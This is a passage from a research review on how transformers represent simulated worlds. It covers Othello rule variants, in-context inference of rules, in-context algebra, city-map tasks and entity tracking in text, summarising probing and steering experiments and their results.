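This is hardly surprising for NoMidFlip, because the two games agree about most squares and the two probes therefore learn from nearly the same labels. The cosine similarity of their directions is about 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) DelFlank is more informative because the similarity is only about 0.67. But the team added the probe directions at all eight layers, and a strong intervention in roughly the right direction may work as well as a precise one. The result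 shows that the two representations overlap a good deal, but not that they are the same.

### How the network chooses the rules

The network needs more than a shared board representation, since it has to predict different moves for the two games. In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, probes for the probability of each game did no better at layers 1–4 than a baseline given only the list of moves. From layer 5 on, they were about 90% accurate.

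The team traced this change to three components. The MLP in layer 4 amplifies a faint early signal about which game is in progress by about fivefold. It does this through the squares where the games differ, and the strength of its output for a square had a correlation of 0.975 with how often the two games put different discs there. One attention head in layer 5 then carries the signal onwards, and the MLP in layer 5 adds to it. Switching off that head reduced the signal ten times as much as switching off the next most important head in the layer.

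They then steered these components during openings that were still legal in both games and measured Othello's share of the probability on moves that only one of the games allows. In the example above, this share is the probability of F4 divided by the total for F4, C6, E1 and E7. For an ideal observer, it is 31%. Across the test openings, the share averaged 48% without steering, 68% with steering towards Othello and 1% with steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering the next most important head had no effect. The team chose the steering directions on one set of openings and tested them on another, so this is good evidence that the circuit selects the rules, though steering worked much more completely towards NoMidFlip than towards Othello.

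Switching off the circuit lowered the total probability of legal moves, the usual measure of success, only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A test that averages over all positions can easily miss a fault in how a network chooses between worlds, because the choice doesn't matter in most positions.

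The network trained on Othello and DelFlank behaved differently. DelFlank allows so many moves that its random games soon break Othello's rules. Of 20 million DelFlank games, the team expected about 19,500 to still be legal in Othello after five moves and about 19 after ten. A longer opening that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from Othello. On such openings, probes at layer 5 read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering at layer 5 no longer had an effect, but steering at layer 2 moved predictions towards DelFlank and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%.

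Whether a network tracks two possible boards or only one seems to depend on how often the second is useful. When the second game is NoMidFlip, the network tracks both boards and selects one halfway through its layers. When the second game is DelFlank, it selects the Othello board early and largely drops the other, which barely hurts its performance on the training data.

These results come from networks with one architecture, each trained on two games in equal proportions. The team trained each network once, with the same random seed, so the selection between rule sets might happen in different layers in another run. Nobody has checked how a network selects among ten rule sets.

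### One game in two notations

*mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024), a forerunner of *MetaOthello*, kept the rules of Othello fixed and varied the tokens by writing games in several artificial languages. In the simplest kind, each language had its own token for every square, so C5 might be token 12 in one language and token 87 in another. Other kinds split a move into up to three tokens or used separate tokens for its column and row.

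The test was to train a probe on games in one language and apply it to games in another. In a network trained on two of the simplest languages, the probe classified about 96% of squares correctly in the language it was trained on but only 53% in the other. Edits made with the wrong language's probe left 2.75 errors per board, no better than making no edit (2.68).

Accuracy across languages rose to 97% when two squares had the same token in both languages. Pairs with more complicated languages needed four shared tokens. Natural languages share names, numbers and loanwords, so web text contains many shared tokens. With 20 languages and no shared tokens, the languages formed clusters. A probe trained on one language worked well on others in the same cluster but badly on languages outside it.

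*MetaOthello* ran a similar experiment with a variant called Iago, which has Othello's rules but scrambled tokens. It trained 192 probe directions for each notation, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The two notations' directions for the same fact, such as "C3 is mine", had a similarity of only about 0.03, no higher than for shuffled probes.

They then looked for the rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best turned one set of directions into the other. If **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ are the matching directions, this is the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

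Σ ‖R**a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ‖².

A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it can match the two sets only if both have the same internal arrangement. After the rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes. A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even unrelated sets of 192 directions fairly close, so the evidence for a common arrangement is the gap between the two figures.

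The team also fitted a single rotation matrix, shared across all layers, to the network's activations on pairs of games in the two notations. When they gave it a game in ordinary notation and rotated its activations at any one of the first seven layers, the network predicted the correct moves in Iago's notation almost perfectly. Without the rotation, α for those moves was −2.9, far worse than guessing.

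These results agree with mOthello's, even though mOthello reports a failure to align and the other paper reports a success. Hua and colleagues applied the same probe to both languages without any rotation, and the similarity of 0.03 suggests that Iago would have failed that test too. Both networks seem to have learned two copies of the same arrangement, in different directions.

That leaves open whether the network stores one representation of the board or a separate copy for each notation. Even with separate copies, a rotation could swap them, and the layers that handle Iago would then process the result. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by switching off attention heads and neurons one at a time. If both notations rely on one system, a component that matters for one should usually matter for the other.

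A shared representation also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns in one language will carry over to the other. Hua and colleagues trained networks on two languages using only games with the same first three moves, then continued training with unrestricted games in one language. When the languages shared eight tokens, the network's board representations were well aligned across them, but predictions in the other language got worse. Those predictions improved only when the network used a single set of output tokens for both languages, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

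### Seven kinds of question about one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept the world fixed and varied the tasks the network was trained on. The world consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number. The seven tasks are to find the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, an angle, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a group of others, and whether two lines cross. The network never receives the coordinates, only training sequences that state a question and its answer, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769.

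The state of this world never changes. Othello-GPT must compute a new board state after each move, while Park's network can learn each city's position once and store it in its weights. The experiment therefore resembles a language model learning geography more than one keeping track of a story in progress.

Networks could learn six of the seven tasks when trained on each alone, and linear probes could recover city coordinates from the resulting networks. But the arrangement of the cities in their internal representations depended on the task. Training on angles produced a sheet, and training on distances produced something like threads. Networks could not learn the line-crossing task alone but could learn it alongside any other task, perhaps because they learned the cities' locations from the other task.

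Park compared networks using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, let K*ᵢⱼ* be the inner product of its vectors for cities *i* and *j*, after subtracting the average vector, and let L*ᵢⱼ* be the same for another network. Then

CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² × Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 when the cities have the same arrangement in both networks, apart from rotation and scale. Between networks trained on different single tasks, CKA was as low as 0.48. Between networks trained on two tasks each, it was always above 0.84, even when they had no task in common. Training on a third task increased CKA little in most layers.

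Park takes this as partial support for one explanation of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that increasingly capable models converge on similar representations of the world. According to this explanation, the more tasks a network must learn, the fewer representations work for all of them, so networks trained on many tasks should have more similar representations.

Adding tasks also increased the number of different questions a network saw. Each task came with a million questions, so a network with two tasks saw twice as many different questions as a network with one, although every network processed 42 million in total, including repeats. Training a single-task network on two million different questions would show how much of the increase comes from the variety of tasks.

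Network width and depth can affect similarity scores such as CKA, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) introduced a correction for this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that CKA's tendency to rise with model size largely disappeared after the correction, while measures of whether two models agree on an item's nearest neighbours still rose. Park's networks were all the same size, so this criticism doesn't directly undermine his comparison, but checking whether the networks agree on each city's nearest neighbours would make it more convincing.

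### Adding cities to a finished network

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and continued training a network that had already learned all seven tasks. He trained it on 100,000 questions about Atlantis from a single task, together with some of the original data. If the network used one map for all seven tasks, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have helped it with the other six.

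Training the network on angles made it much better at answering other kinds of questions about Atlantis, but after training on distances it could answer only questions about distance.

Next Park trained on two tasks at a time, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two members:

improvement from *j* and *k* together = max(improvement from *j*, improvement from *k*).

Task pairs that included distance fell short of this. Dilution can't easily explain the shortfall, because each task kept its full 100,000 questions and the other pairs didn't show the same problem. When Park trained a probe on ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis, its errors were nearly ten times as large in networks whose new training included distance. These networks had apparently stored the Atlantis cities outside the map they used for ordinary ones.

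A network trained on the Atlantis cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis didn't cause the problem. Doubling the network's width didn't remove the problem.

Park calls distance a "divergent" task because the network trained on it alone had a representation less similar to the other networks' than any other. These similarities partly predicted which tasks would help each other during the later training. But only distance stood out clearly, so there's little basis for a general rule about divergent tasks. It's also unclear why distance should be the exception. A perimeter is a sum of distances, yet task pairs that included perimeter did badly only when the other task was distance.

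Together with mOthello, the study gives researchers reason not to infer too much from a tidy representation. A probe can show that a network has one map at the end of training, but not that further training will update that map. Researchers would need separate tests to learn whether the same happens when they fine-tune web-trained models.

### From two games to the web

These experiments suggest that a single network can learn two conflicting rule sets without labels, predict almost ideally when the context doesn't determine which set applies, and reuse much of one board representation for both. They don't show that web-trained models organise their knowledge this way, mainly because the number and frequency of worlds may differ in web data.

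A network with 512 dimensions has room for two separate boards, but fifty would have to overlap, so training on more worlds should put more pressure on the network to share representations between them. The clusters in the 20-language network suggest that this sharing may be partial and hard to predict. Training on ten or more Othello variants, some closely related and some not, would show whether this also happens with rules. The network could still learn every variant during training and later only select among them, which is easier than working out new rules in every sequence.

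Unequal frequency could matter even more. If NoMidFlip made up 1% of the training games instead of half, the combined probability of the three moves that only NoMidFlip allows after the example opening would fall from 18.75% to 0.375%. The network would then gain very little from tracking NoMidFlip's board. It stopped tracking the DelFlank board under similar conditions, although in that case the ambiguous openings were rare and the game itself was common. The web contains a great many worlds that are rare and also rarely produce ambiguous text.

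The evidence on unequal frequency comes from multilingual models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on data that was 20% to 90% English still performed well in their other languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that in mGPT, a web-trained model, how common a language was in the training data was only weakly related to how well its grammatical mechanisms worked in other languages for two of the three constructions studied, contrary to the researchers' expectations. How similar the language was to the others mattered more.

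This is mildly encouraging for rare notations, but it may not apply to rare games, because different languages mostly describe the same world. A sentence about Paris in a common language can help a model with a sentence about Paris in a rare one, whereas a common game with different rules may mislead it about a rare game. Researchers could test this by training Othello networks with NoMidFlip as 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of games, keeping the number of NoMidFlip games fixed so that networks don't get less practice at it when it is rarer. For notations, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) offers a design to follow. It trains small networks on facts in two synthetic languages, varying how many facts appear in both and how unequal their frequencies are.

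### Worlds that affect each other

A news story may follow an election, a court case and a family quarrel that all affect one another. Some experiments include this kind of interaction, but only between small abstract processes. In one experiment by Shai and colleagues, five processes formed a chain in which each depended on the outputs of those before it, and the network still represented them separately. Ehrlich and colleagues found the same for two processes that influenced each other.

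A network can hold separate beliefs about processes that influence each other because their outputs are visible. At each step, process A influences process B only through A's output, so once an observer has seen that output, learning more about A's hidden state wouldn't improve the estimate of B's. If beliefs about the two start out independent, they stay independent.

Keeping a separate belief for each process takes fewer dimensions than a joint belief here too, as it did for independent processes. Ehrlich and colleagues arranged up to five processes in a ring, each passing its output to the next. With five processes, separate beliefs need 40 dimensions, while a joint belief needs 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048. The dimensions the networks used closely matched the prediction for separate beliefs.

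The saving in dimensions shrinks when part of the interaction is hidden. In another experiment, the team removed one process's outputs from the record. An ideal observer then had to track how the two states depended on each other, and its beliefs occupied about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The trained networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. Stories leave out many of the links between the things they describe, so they probably resemble this case more than the fully visible one.

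No published experiment seems to link two worlds with rules as rich as a board game's. A minimal one could use two Othello boards, A and B, each with its own move tokens. Random legal moves would alternate between the boards. Whenever a move on A flips a disc, any disc on the same square of B would flip too, but moves on B wouldn't affect A. The training data would list every move but not the flips, so a network couldn't track B without working out which discs flipped on A.

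Suppose the first move is C5 on board A. It turns D5 black there, and therefore on B too. Black then makes the first move on B:

| | Legal first moves on B | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Boards not linked | C5, D6, E3, F4 | 25% |
| Boards linked | E3, F3, F4 | 33.3% |

A network that treated the boards as separate would give half its probability to illegal moves. The simulator still supplies all four parts of ground truth, and a control network could train on the same arrangement without the link. Researchers could then edit the representation of A in the network trained with the link, so that the next move there traps different discs, and check whether its predictions for B change to match the simulator. The same edit in the control network should not change the predictions for B.

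## What changes when the rules differ from one sequence to the next?

A network that trains on two games can learn both sets of rules, and then only has to identify which game a sequence comes from. When every sequence has its own rules, the network can't learn each set in advance. Training adjusts the weights gradually over many sequences, so the weights can store only what those sequences share. The network has to infer the rest from the current sequence, which is called in-context inference.

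Models trained on web text need to store some rules and infer others from context. English grammar hardly changes between documents, so a model can store it. But a novel introduces its own characters, a contract defines "the Supplier" in its first clause, and a program may contain a function called "clean" that works differently from any other function with that name.

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, built a small setting with this division. Each token depends on one of the last few tokens. A table π gives the probability of each next token after the token it depends on, and this table never changes, so a network can store it. The weights λ, which set how often the next token depends on the last token, the one before it and so on, are new in every sequence. The best possible prediction for token *j* is

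P(*j*) = Σ λ̂ᵍ π(*y*ᵍ, *j*),

where *y*ᵍ is the token *g* places back and λ̂ᵍ is the average value of its weight, given the sequence so far. Suppose these averages are 0.7 for the last token and 0.3 for the one before. If π gives "b" a probability of 0.9 after the first of these and 0.2 after the other, the prediction for "b" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. Small transformers learned a close match to the fixed table, and their predictions resembled those of a simple procedure for estimating the weights from the sequence.

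### Working out the rules from observations

Suppose a designer gives Othello ten yes-or-no options, such as whether diagonal lines count, and sets each at random for every game. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely rule sets. If each observation excludes half of those that remain, ten observations identify the rules:

| Observations | Rule sets left | Probability of the true rules |
|---|---|---|
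| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

Until then, the best prediction averages over the remaining rule sets, just as it averages over possible boards when a move is hidden. If four rule sets remain, and two lead to token A and two to token B, the model should give each token a probability of 50%.

Real games are usually less informative. In the example of the club that ignores diagonals, if the first move is C5, a reply of C6 would prove that diagonals count, but a reply of C4 would only lower the probability that they do from 50% to 40%. If each observation excluded a tenth of the remaining rule sets instead of half, identifying one of 1,024 would take about 66 observations.

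The number of rule sets a network trains on partly determines whether it can infer a new one or only select among familiar ones.

### How many rule sets are enough?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the classic experiment on this. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples of one rule, which multiplies eight input numbers by a vector **w** of eight hidden weights and adds up the results, with some noise. The team drew a fixed set of these vectors for training, then tested the network on new ones.

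They compared it with two ideal predictors. One knows the training vectors and averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

**ŵ** = Σ **w**ᵢ exp(−*E*ᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−*E*ᵢ/2σ²),

where *E*ᵢ is the total squared error of vector *i* and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, which is ideal when **w** could be any vector from a normal distribution:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**.

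Here X holds the inputs so far, **y** holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the network behaved like the predictor based only on those vectors, and did badly on new ones. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. The team placed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Below it, training on more sequences per vector made the network rely more on the vectors it had seen, whereas above it the extra sequences brought the network closer to ridge regression. Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse on its training tasks than it could have, because it didn't use the fact that only certain vectors occurred.

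A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while larger networks and longer vectors raised it, so it is a poor guide to how many variants of Othello a network would need.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that one network can both retrieve familiar rules and learn new ones. They used rolls of biased dice, regression problems and Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks made up the rest.

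On the common tasks, the network's activations were close to a weighted average of three directions, one for each task. The weights tracked the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each task. For unfamiliar tasks, the network relied on statistics of the current sequence, such as how often each face of the die had come up. With enough rare tasks in training, it stored these statistics in directions nearly at right angles to the three task directions.

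The team then suppressed each set of directions in turn. In the table, 100% means the network lost all the benefit it gained from reading the context, and higher figures mean it did even worse.

| Setting | Directions suppressed | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Common tasks | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Sequence statistics | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Common tasks | 132% | 13% |
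| Markov chains | Sequence statistics | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Common tasks | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Sequence statistics | 3% | 85% |

This is good evidence for two largely separate mechanisms. It is less clear what makes a network develop the mechanism for new tasks. Adding rare tasks normally leaves fewer sequences for each task. When Yan and colleagues kept the number of sequences per task fixed, the switch to learning new tasks disappeared over the range they could test. They concluded that the switch depends on the amount of data per task. This is in some tension with the regression study, where extra sequences per task helped with new tasks once there were enough tasks. Designers can avoid the problem by drawing new rules for every sequence, so that no set of rules is repeated often.

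The tidy geometry also has limits. When the team hid strings of balanced brackets among random digits, the task and the last few brackets no longer accounted for the network's activations, because a closing bracket can match one opened much earlier. An Othello board also depends on the whole game, so a network that infers Othello rules may not have such tidy geometry.

### Letters that change their meaning

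The numbers in a regression problem mean the same thing in every sequence. In *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), each sequence consists of 200 facts such as kk=p, and even the meanings of the letters change from one sequence to the next.

The facts come from finite groups, which are systems of arithmetic like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with three hours, 1 + 2 = 0. If k, m and p stand for these hours in some unknown order, and a sequence begins mk=k, kk=p, then m must be zero because it leaves k unchanged. So km is also k. Combining k with different elements always gives different answers, and since km is k and kk is p, kp must be m. The letters can stand for different hours in the next sequence, where p might be zero.

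The main network had four layers and trained on clocks with three to ten hours and on the symmetries of a triangle, square and pentagon. It could answer about 90% of the questions at the end of 200 facts by copying from earlier in the sequence. Todd and colleagues therefore tested it on questions such as kp when neither kp nor pk had appeared earlier. It was still almost always right, even for three eight-element groups that were absent from training.

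The network learned several shortcuts that work in mathematical groups. One attention head copies the answer to an identical question, or to the reversed question if there is no identical one. Copying from the reversed question is a mistake when order matters, and on reversed questions in the symmetry groups, the head's top choice was right only 32.5% of the time. Other parts of the network recognise the zero element and rule out answers already taken. The network was much weaker at chaining facts together. On questions that required this, its accuracy was about 60% after 50 facts and 40% after 200.

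These shortcuts explain some of the results on systems that aren't groups. In a quasigroup, each element still appears once in every row and column of the table, but facts don't chain together as they do in a group. The network reached at most 50% accuracy on new quasigroup questions, but up to 100% on those it could answer by elimination alone. On magmas, whose tables needn't follow any pattern, it scored close to zero. If a table is filled in at random, the known entries give no information about a missing one, so even an ideal observer could only guess, and a low score needn't mean the network failed to infer the rules. The network may have done worse than guessing because it kept ruling out answers that were allowed to repeat.

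The task is also hard to learn. With 128 numbers at each position, the network got 13% of new questions right, compared with 61% with 256 and 97% with 512. Training usually took 30,000 to 75,000 steps, and accuracy on new questions stayed low for a long time before rising abruptly. Surprisingly, networks learned sooner when each sequence mixed more groups, perhaps because copying worked less often.

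### Do web-trained models use what they infer?

The letters in these sequences get their meaning only from the facts, whereas a web-trained model has already learned what ordinary words mean. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether context could override those meanings. They placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, took a random walk between neighbouring squares, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B without training it further.

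They averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the two directions that varied most. As the list grew, the words' positions in the plot came to resemble the grid. To measure this, the team used

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖²,

where **h**ᵢ is the average vector for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 for other pairs. *E* fell with more context and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words.

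New arrangements didn't always override the words' existing meanings. When researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order still dominated the activations, and the new ring appeared only in weaker directions. Even so, the model learned to predict the scrambled order well.

The grid may have a simple explanation. Attention can add some information about the previous word to the current word's activations. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging would mix a little of each word's neighbours into its vector. That alone could bring neighbours closer together and produce a grid in the plot. Park and colleagues found that changing the activations along the plotted directions affected the model's predictions, but they describe this test as preliminary, and it covered only the next step of the walk.

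In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could use such a map for anything else. They tested three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. When the walk was part of the model's unfinished reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to begin a new reply, they often failed to give a valid word, even though their activations matched the map equally well in both cases.

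In a second task, the model saw the walk, then examples that paired each word with the word two squares below it, and had to apply this rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the 16-word grid and generally poor elsewhere. A rule of one square down gave similar results on that grid, but under that rule a model could score 33% by naming any neighbour it had seen. When Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on both rules. So these models could often infer the rule from examples, and they struggled mainly to use a map they had inferred themselves.

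GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines but very badly on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when they received the coordinates. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

Models trained on web text can also adjust to a narrator. Yan and colleagues gave a version of Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements by one of three invented people. In the model's activations, the weight on the correct person rose from 0.33 to 0.95. The researchers didn't intervene on these activations, though. Recognising a type of person may also be closer to retrieving a familiar task than to learning a new one.

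The toy and web-trained results appear to conflict. The algebra network worked out new meanings and used them almost perfectly, while web-trained models formed a map but mostly failed to use it. Training could explain the difference, because every algebra sequence rewards the network for using what it has inferred, and few web pages reward a model for using a map inferred from a random walk. But the tests also differ. The algebra questions have the same form as the facts before them, so they are more like continuing the walk, which the web-trained models did well. A fairer comparison would train a small network only on walks, then ask it for the word two squares down. If it also failed, web training would not explain the failure.

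### Held-out rules as a test

Changing the rules mainly helps by making the test stricter. Under fixed rules, a network may predict correctly because it has memorised the rules, or even the positions. A rule set that never appeared in training can't be in the weights, so a network that predicts well under it must have inferred something from the sequence. The test still needs a baseline for copying, as the algebra experiment shows.

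How hard it is for a network to handle new rules depends partly on what is new about them. Suppose diagonals count in some training games and passing is optional in others, but no training game has both rules. A test game with both is much easier for the network than one with an option it has never seen, because only the combination is new. Researchers should report the two kinds of test separately.

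Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, tried the harder kind with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games whose rules players have to discover. Their networks are world models in the reinforcement-learning sense, because they predict the next frame after an action. The team trained the networks on some of 25 games and tested them on the others. They scored only the squares that a rule had changed, since copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of all squares right.

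A network with fixed weights that saw three frames at a time predicted 18.4% of the changed squares correctly. One with a memory of the whole recording reached only 24.0%, so in-context inference contributed little. Updating the weights after every step raised accuracy to 69.1%. Training on fewer than 20 games may have given the network too little variety to learn how to infer new rules, but the team didn't test this by varying the number of games.

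Finding the ground truth took a lot of work. Onoda and colleagues wrote descriptions of 107 effects, checked them against the game programs and added code to record when each one occurred. They kept 69 rules that occurred often enough to test. Building every game from a list of options, as in the Othello example, avoids most of this work because the generator can save each game's settings. But then the games contain only the kinds of rules that the designer thought of.

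The designer also decides how common each rule set is, which can matter more than the evidence in a sequence. After five observations that each exclude half of the 1,024 rule sets, the true one has a probability of 3.1% if all were equally likely. Now suppose that half of all games use the standard rules and the other 1,023 rule sets share the rest. If the same five observations fit the standard rules, their probability is

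0.5 / (0.5 + 31 × 0.5/1,023) ≈ 97%.

Web text is probably closer to this second case, since most documents use words in their usual senses. A network trained on equally likely rule sets may therefore adopt new rules much more readily than a model trained on web text.

With 1,024 rule sets, the simulator can replay a game under each one, so researchers can compute the best possible prediction exactly. With forty options, there would be about a trillion rule sets, and researchers would usually have to estimate that prediction from samples. Continuous rules can cause the same difficulty. For example, the average weights in D'Angelo and Flammarion's setting have no exact formula, though numerical methods can approximate them when there are only a few weights.

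The state labels now have two parts, the rules and the board, and the board can depend on the rules. To tell them apart, researchers can look for positions where the rules differ but the board doesn't. After C5 and C4, the discs are the same whether or not diagonals count:

| | Black's legal moves | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonals count | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 | 20% |
| Diagonals don't count | C3, D3, E3 | 33.3% |

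If researchers edit a network's representation of the rule so that diagonals no longer count, the network should stop predicting B3 and F3, but a probe should still recover the same board. The same edit has no correct result after C5 and C6, because C6 would have been illegal under the new rule. Editing the rule therefore has a known correct result only when the game so far is legal under both the old and new rules.

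## What do natural-language descriptions of a simulated world add?

Rewriting Othello moves as English sentences gives a network no new information about the board. But it has a large practical advantage because models trained on web text can already read English. Researchers can therefore check these models directly against a simulator's record instead of extrapolating from a small network to a large one.

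Suppose a simulator moves two objects between three boxes and logs every event. Templates or a language model turn the events into sentences, and the log supplies the state after each one:

| Event in the log | Template | Paraphrase | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | The key is in the red box. The coin is in the blue box. The green box is empty. | Anna keeps a key in the red box and a coin in the blue one. The green box is empty. | key | coin | empty |
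| move(key, red, green) | Anna moves the key from the red box to the green box. | Anna decides that the key belongs in the green box and moves it there. | empty | coin | key |
| move(coin, blue, red) | Anna moves the coin from the blue box to the red box. | She puts the coin where the key used to be. | coin | empty | key |

A description of a simulated world can say that everything in a blue box was moved elsewhere without saying that the box is now empty. That fact is latent, like the colour of a flipped disc in a list of Othello moves. Keeping up with such changes is called entity tracking. To test whether a model does this, researchers can train a probe on the simulator's labels, or put the labels into words and prompt the model for them, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) does. They can also put simulator data into words to produce descriptions of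 invented people to mix into web text, or transcripts for fine-tuning a model as a text simulator.

### Beakers, rooms and boxes

Before Othello-GPT, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used two simulated worlds described in natural language in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. In Alchemy, people wrote instructions to pour, mix and drain coloured liquids in seven beakers. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player types commands such as "open chest" and reads what happens. The team fine-tuned two web-trained models, BART and T5, to continue these texts, then trained linear probes to read the state of the world.

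A TextWorld player may not have opened every chest, so each fact was labeled true, false or unknown. "Unknown" means the text is consistent with some worlds where the fact is true and others where it is false. The labels amount to a belief state without probabilities.

The table shows how often the probes got every fact about an entity right (or about a pair of entities, in TextWorld).

| | Alchemy | TextWorld |
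|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1% | 94.3% |
| Untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

Most of the information the probes recovered came from web training, since fine-tuning added little. The Alchemy result is weaker than the TextWorld result. An Alchemy instruction changes at most two beakers, so guessing that nothing has changed is often right, and the probe closed only about a third of the gap between that guess and a perfect score. Kim and Schuster (2023) questioned the Alchemy result for this reason in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. In TextWorld, the probe closed 83% of the gap left by the best baseline.

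An intervention gave better evidence on Alchemy. The researchers wrote two passages with the same starting state, each of which emptied a different beaker. They then copied the activations for the emptied beaker in the second passage into the first, so that the model should treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original passages.

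Kim and Schuster's test describes the contents of seven boxes, lists operations that change them, and asks what a box contains. Of the models they tried without fine-tuning, only the GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on large amounts of code, could do this. T5 learned to do it to some extent after fine-tuning. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) also found that training on code helped. It separated the cases where no operation affects the box in question, because a model can answer those by copying the opening description.

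Programs lie between Othello notation and prose because they have words and grammar, but each program has only one meaning. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data gave examples of the starting and final grids, followed by the program, but never showed the states in between. Probes read these intermediate states more and more accurately as training went on.

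Jin and Rinard checked whether the probes were interpreting the programs themselves by changing the meanings of the commands, working out the resulting states, and training new probes to read those states from the same activations. A probe that interpreted the programs itself should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old ones, but the new probes did worse. The same control would work for sentences about boxes.

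### Tracking every box or answering on demand

The intervention on T5 shows that a model can use a representation of a changed state, but not that it keeps its representation of the whole world up to date. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the boxes task. Their main models were CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, without fine-tuning. Each passage described seven boxes, gave up to 12 operations and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

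The team trained linear probes on the activations at that final "the". A global probe predicted which box each object was in, if any. A local probe predicted only whether an object was in the queried box. On objects mentioned in the passage, CodeLlama's global probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Its local probes were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Llama showed the same pattern.

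The 90% somewhat overstates the probes' performance, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes. If two out of ten are in the box being probed, a probe that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. CodeLlama's local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. So the model represents the contents of that box, but imperfectly.

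The team tested whether the models store each box's contents earlier, while reading the operation that changes it, by probing the box number in each operation. CodeLlama's probes found only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. The test covered only the last layer and may have missed information in earlier ones, since other probes in the study found information about individual operations mainly around layers 5–10. But those probes also showed that information about removed objects did not accumulate from one operation to the next, which is evidence against the models keeping a running record of each box's contents.

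Tang and colleagues conclude that once the question names a box, the models gather the relevant information from the whole passage in parallel. If the models instead began applying the relevant operations one by one at that point, layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. But earlier and final contents were readable in roughly the same layers.

### A shortcut for removing objects

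When a passage includes "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models seem to mark the jar as removed without tying the mark to Box 2. The mark makes "jar" a less likely answer even when the question asks about a different box. Erasing the mark from the activations at the word "jar" made CodeLlama name the jar again, but erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not.

In the usual test, each object exists only once, so removing it from every box gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of passage where this shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

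| Passage | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
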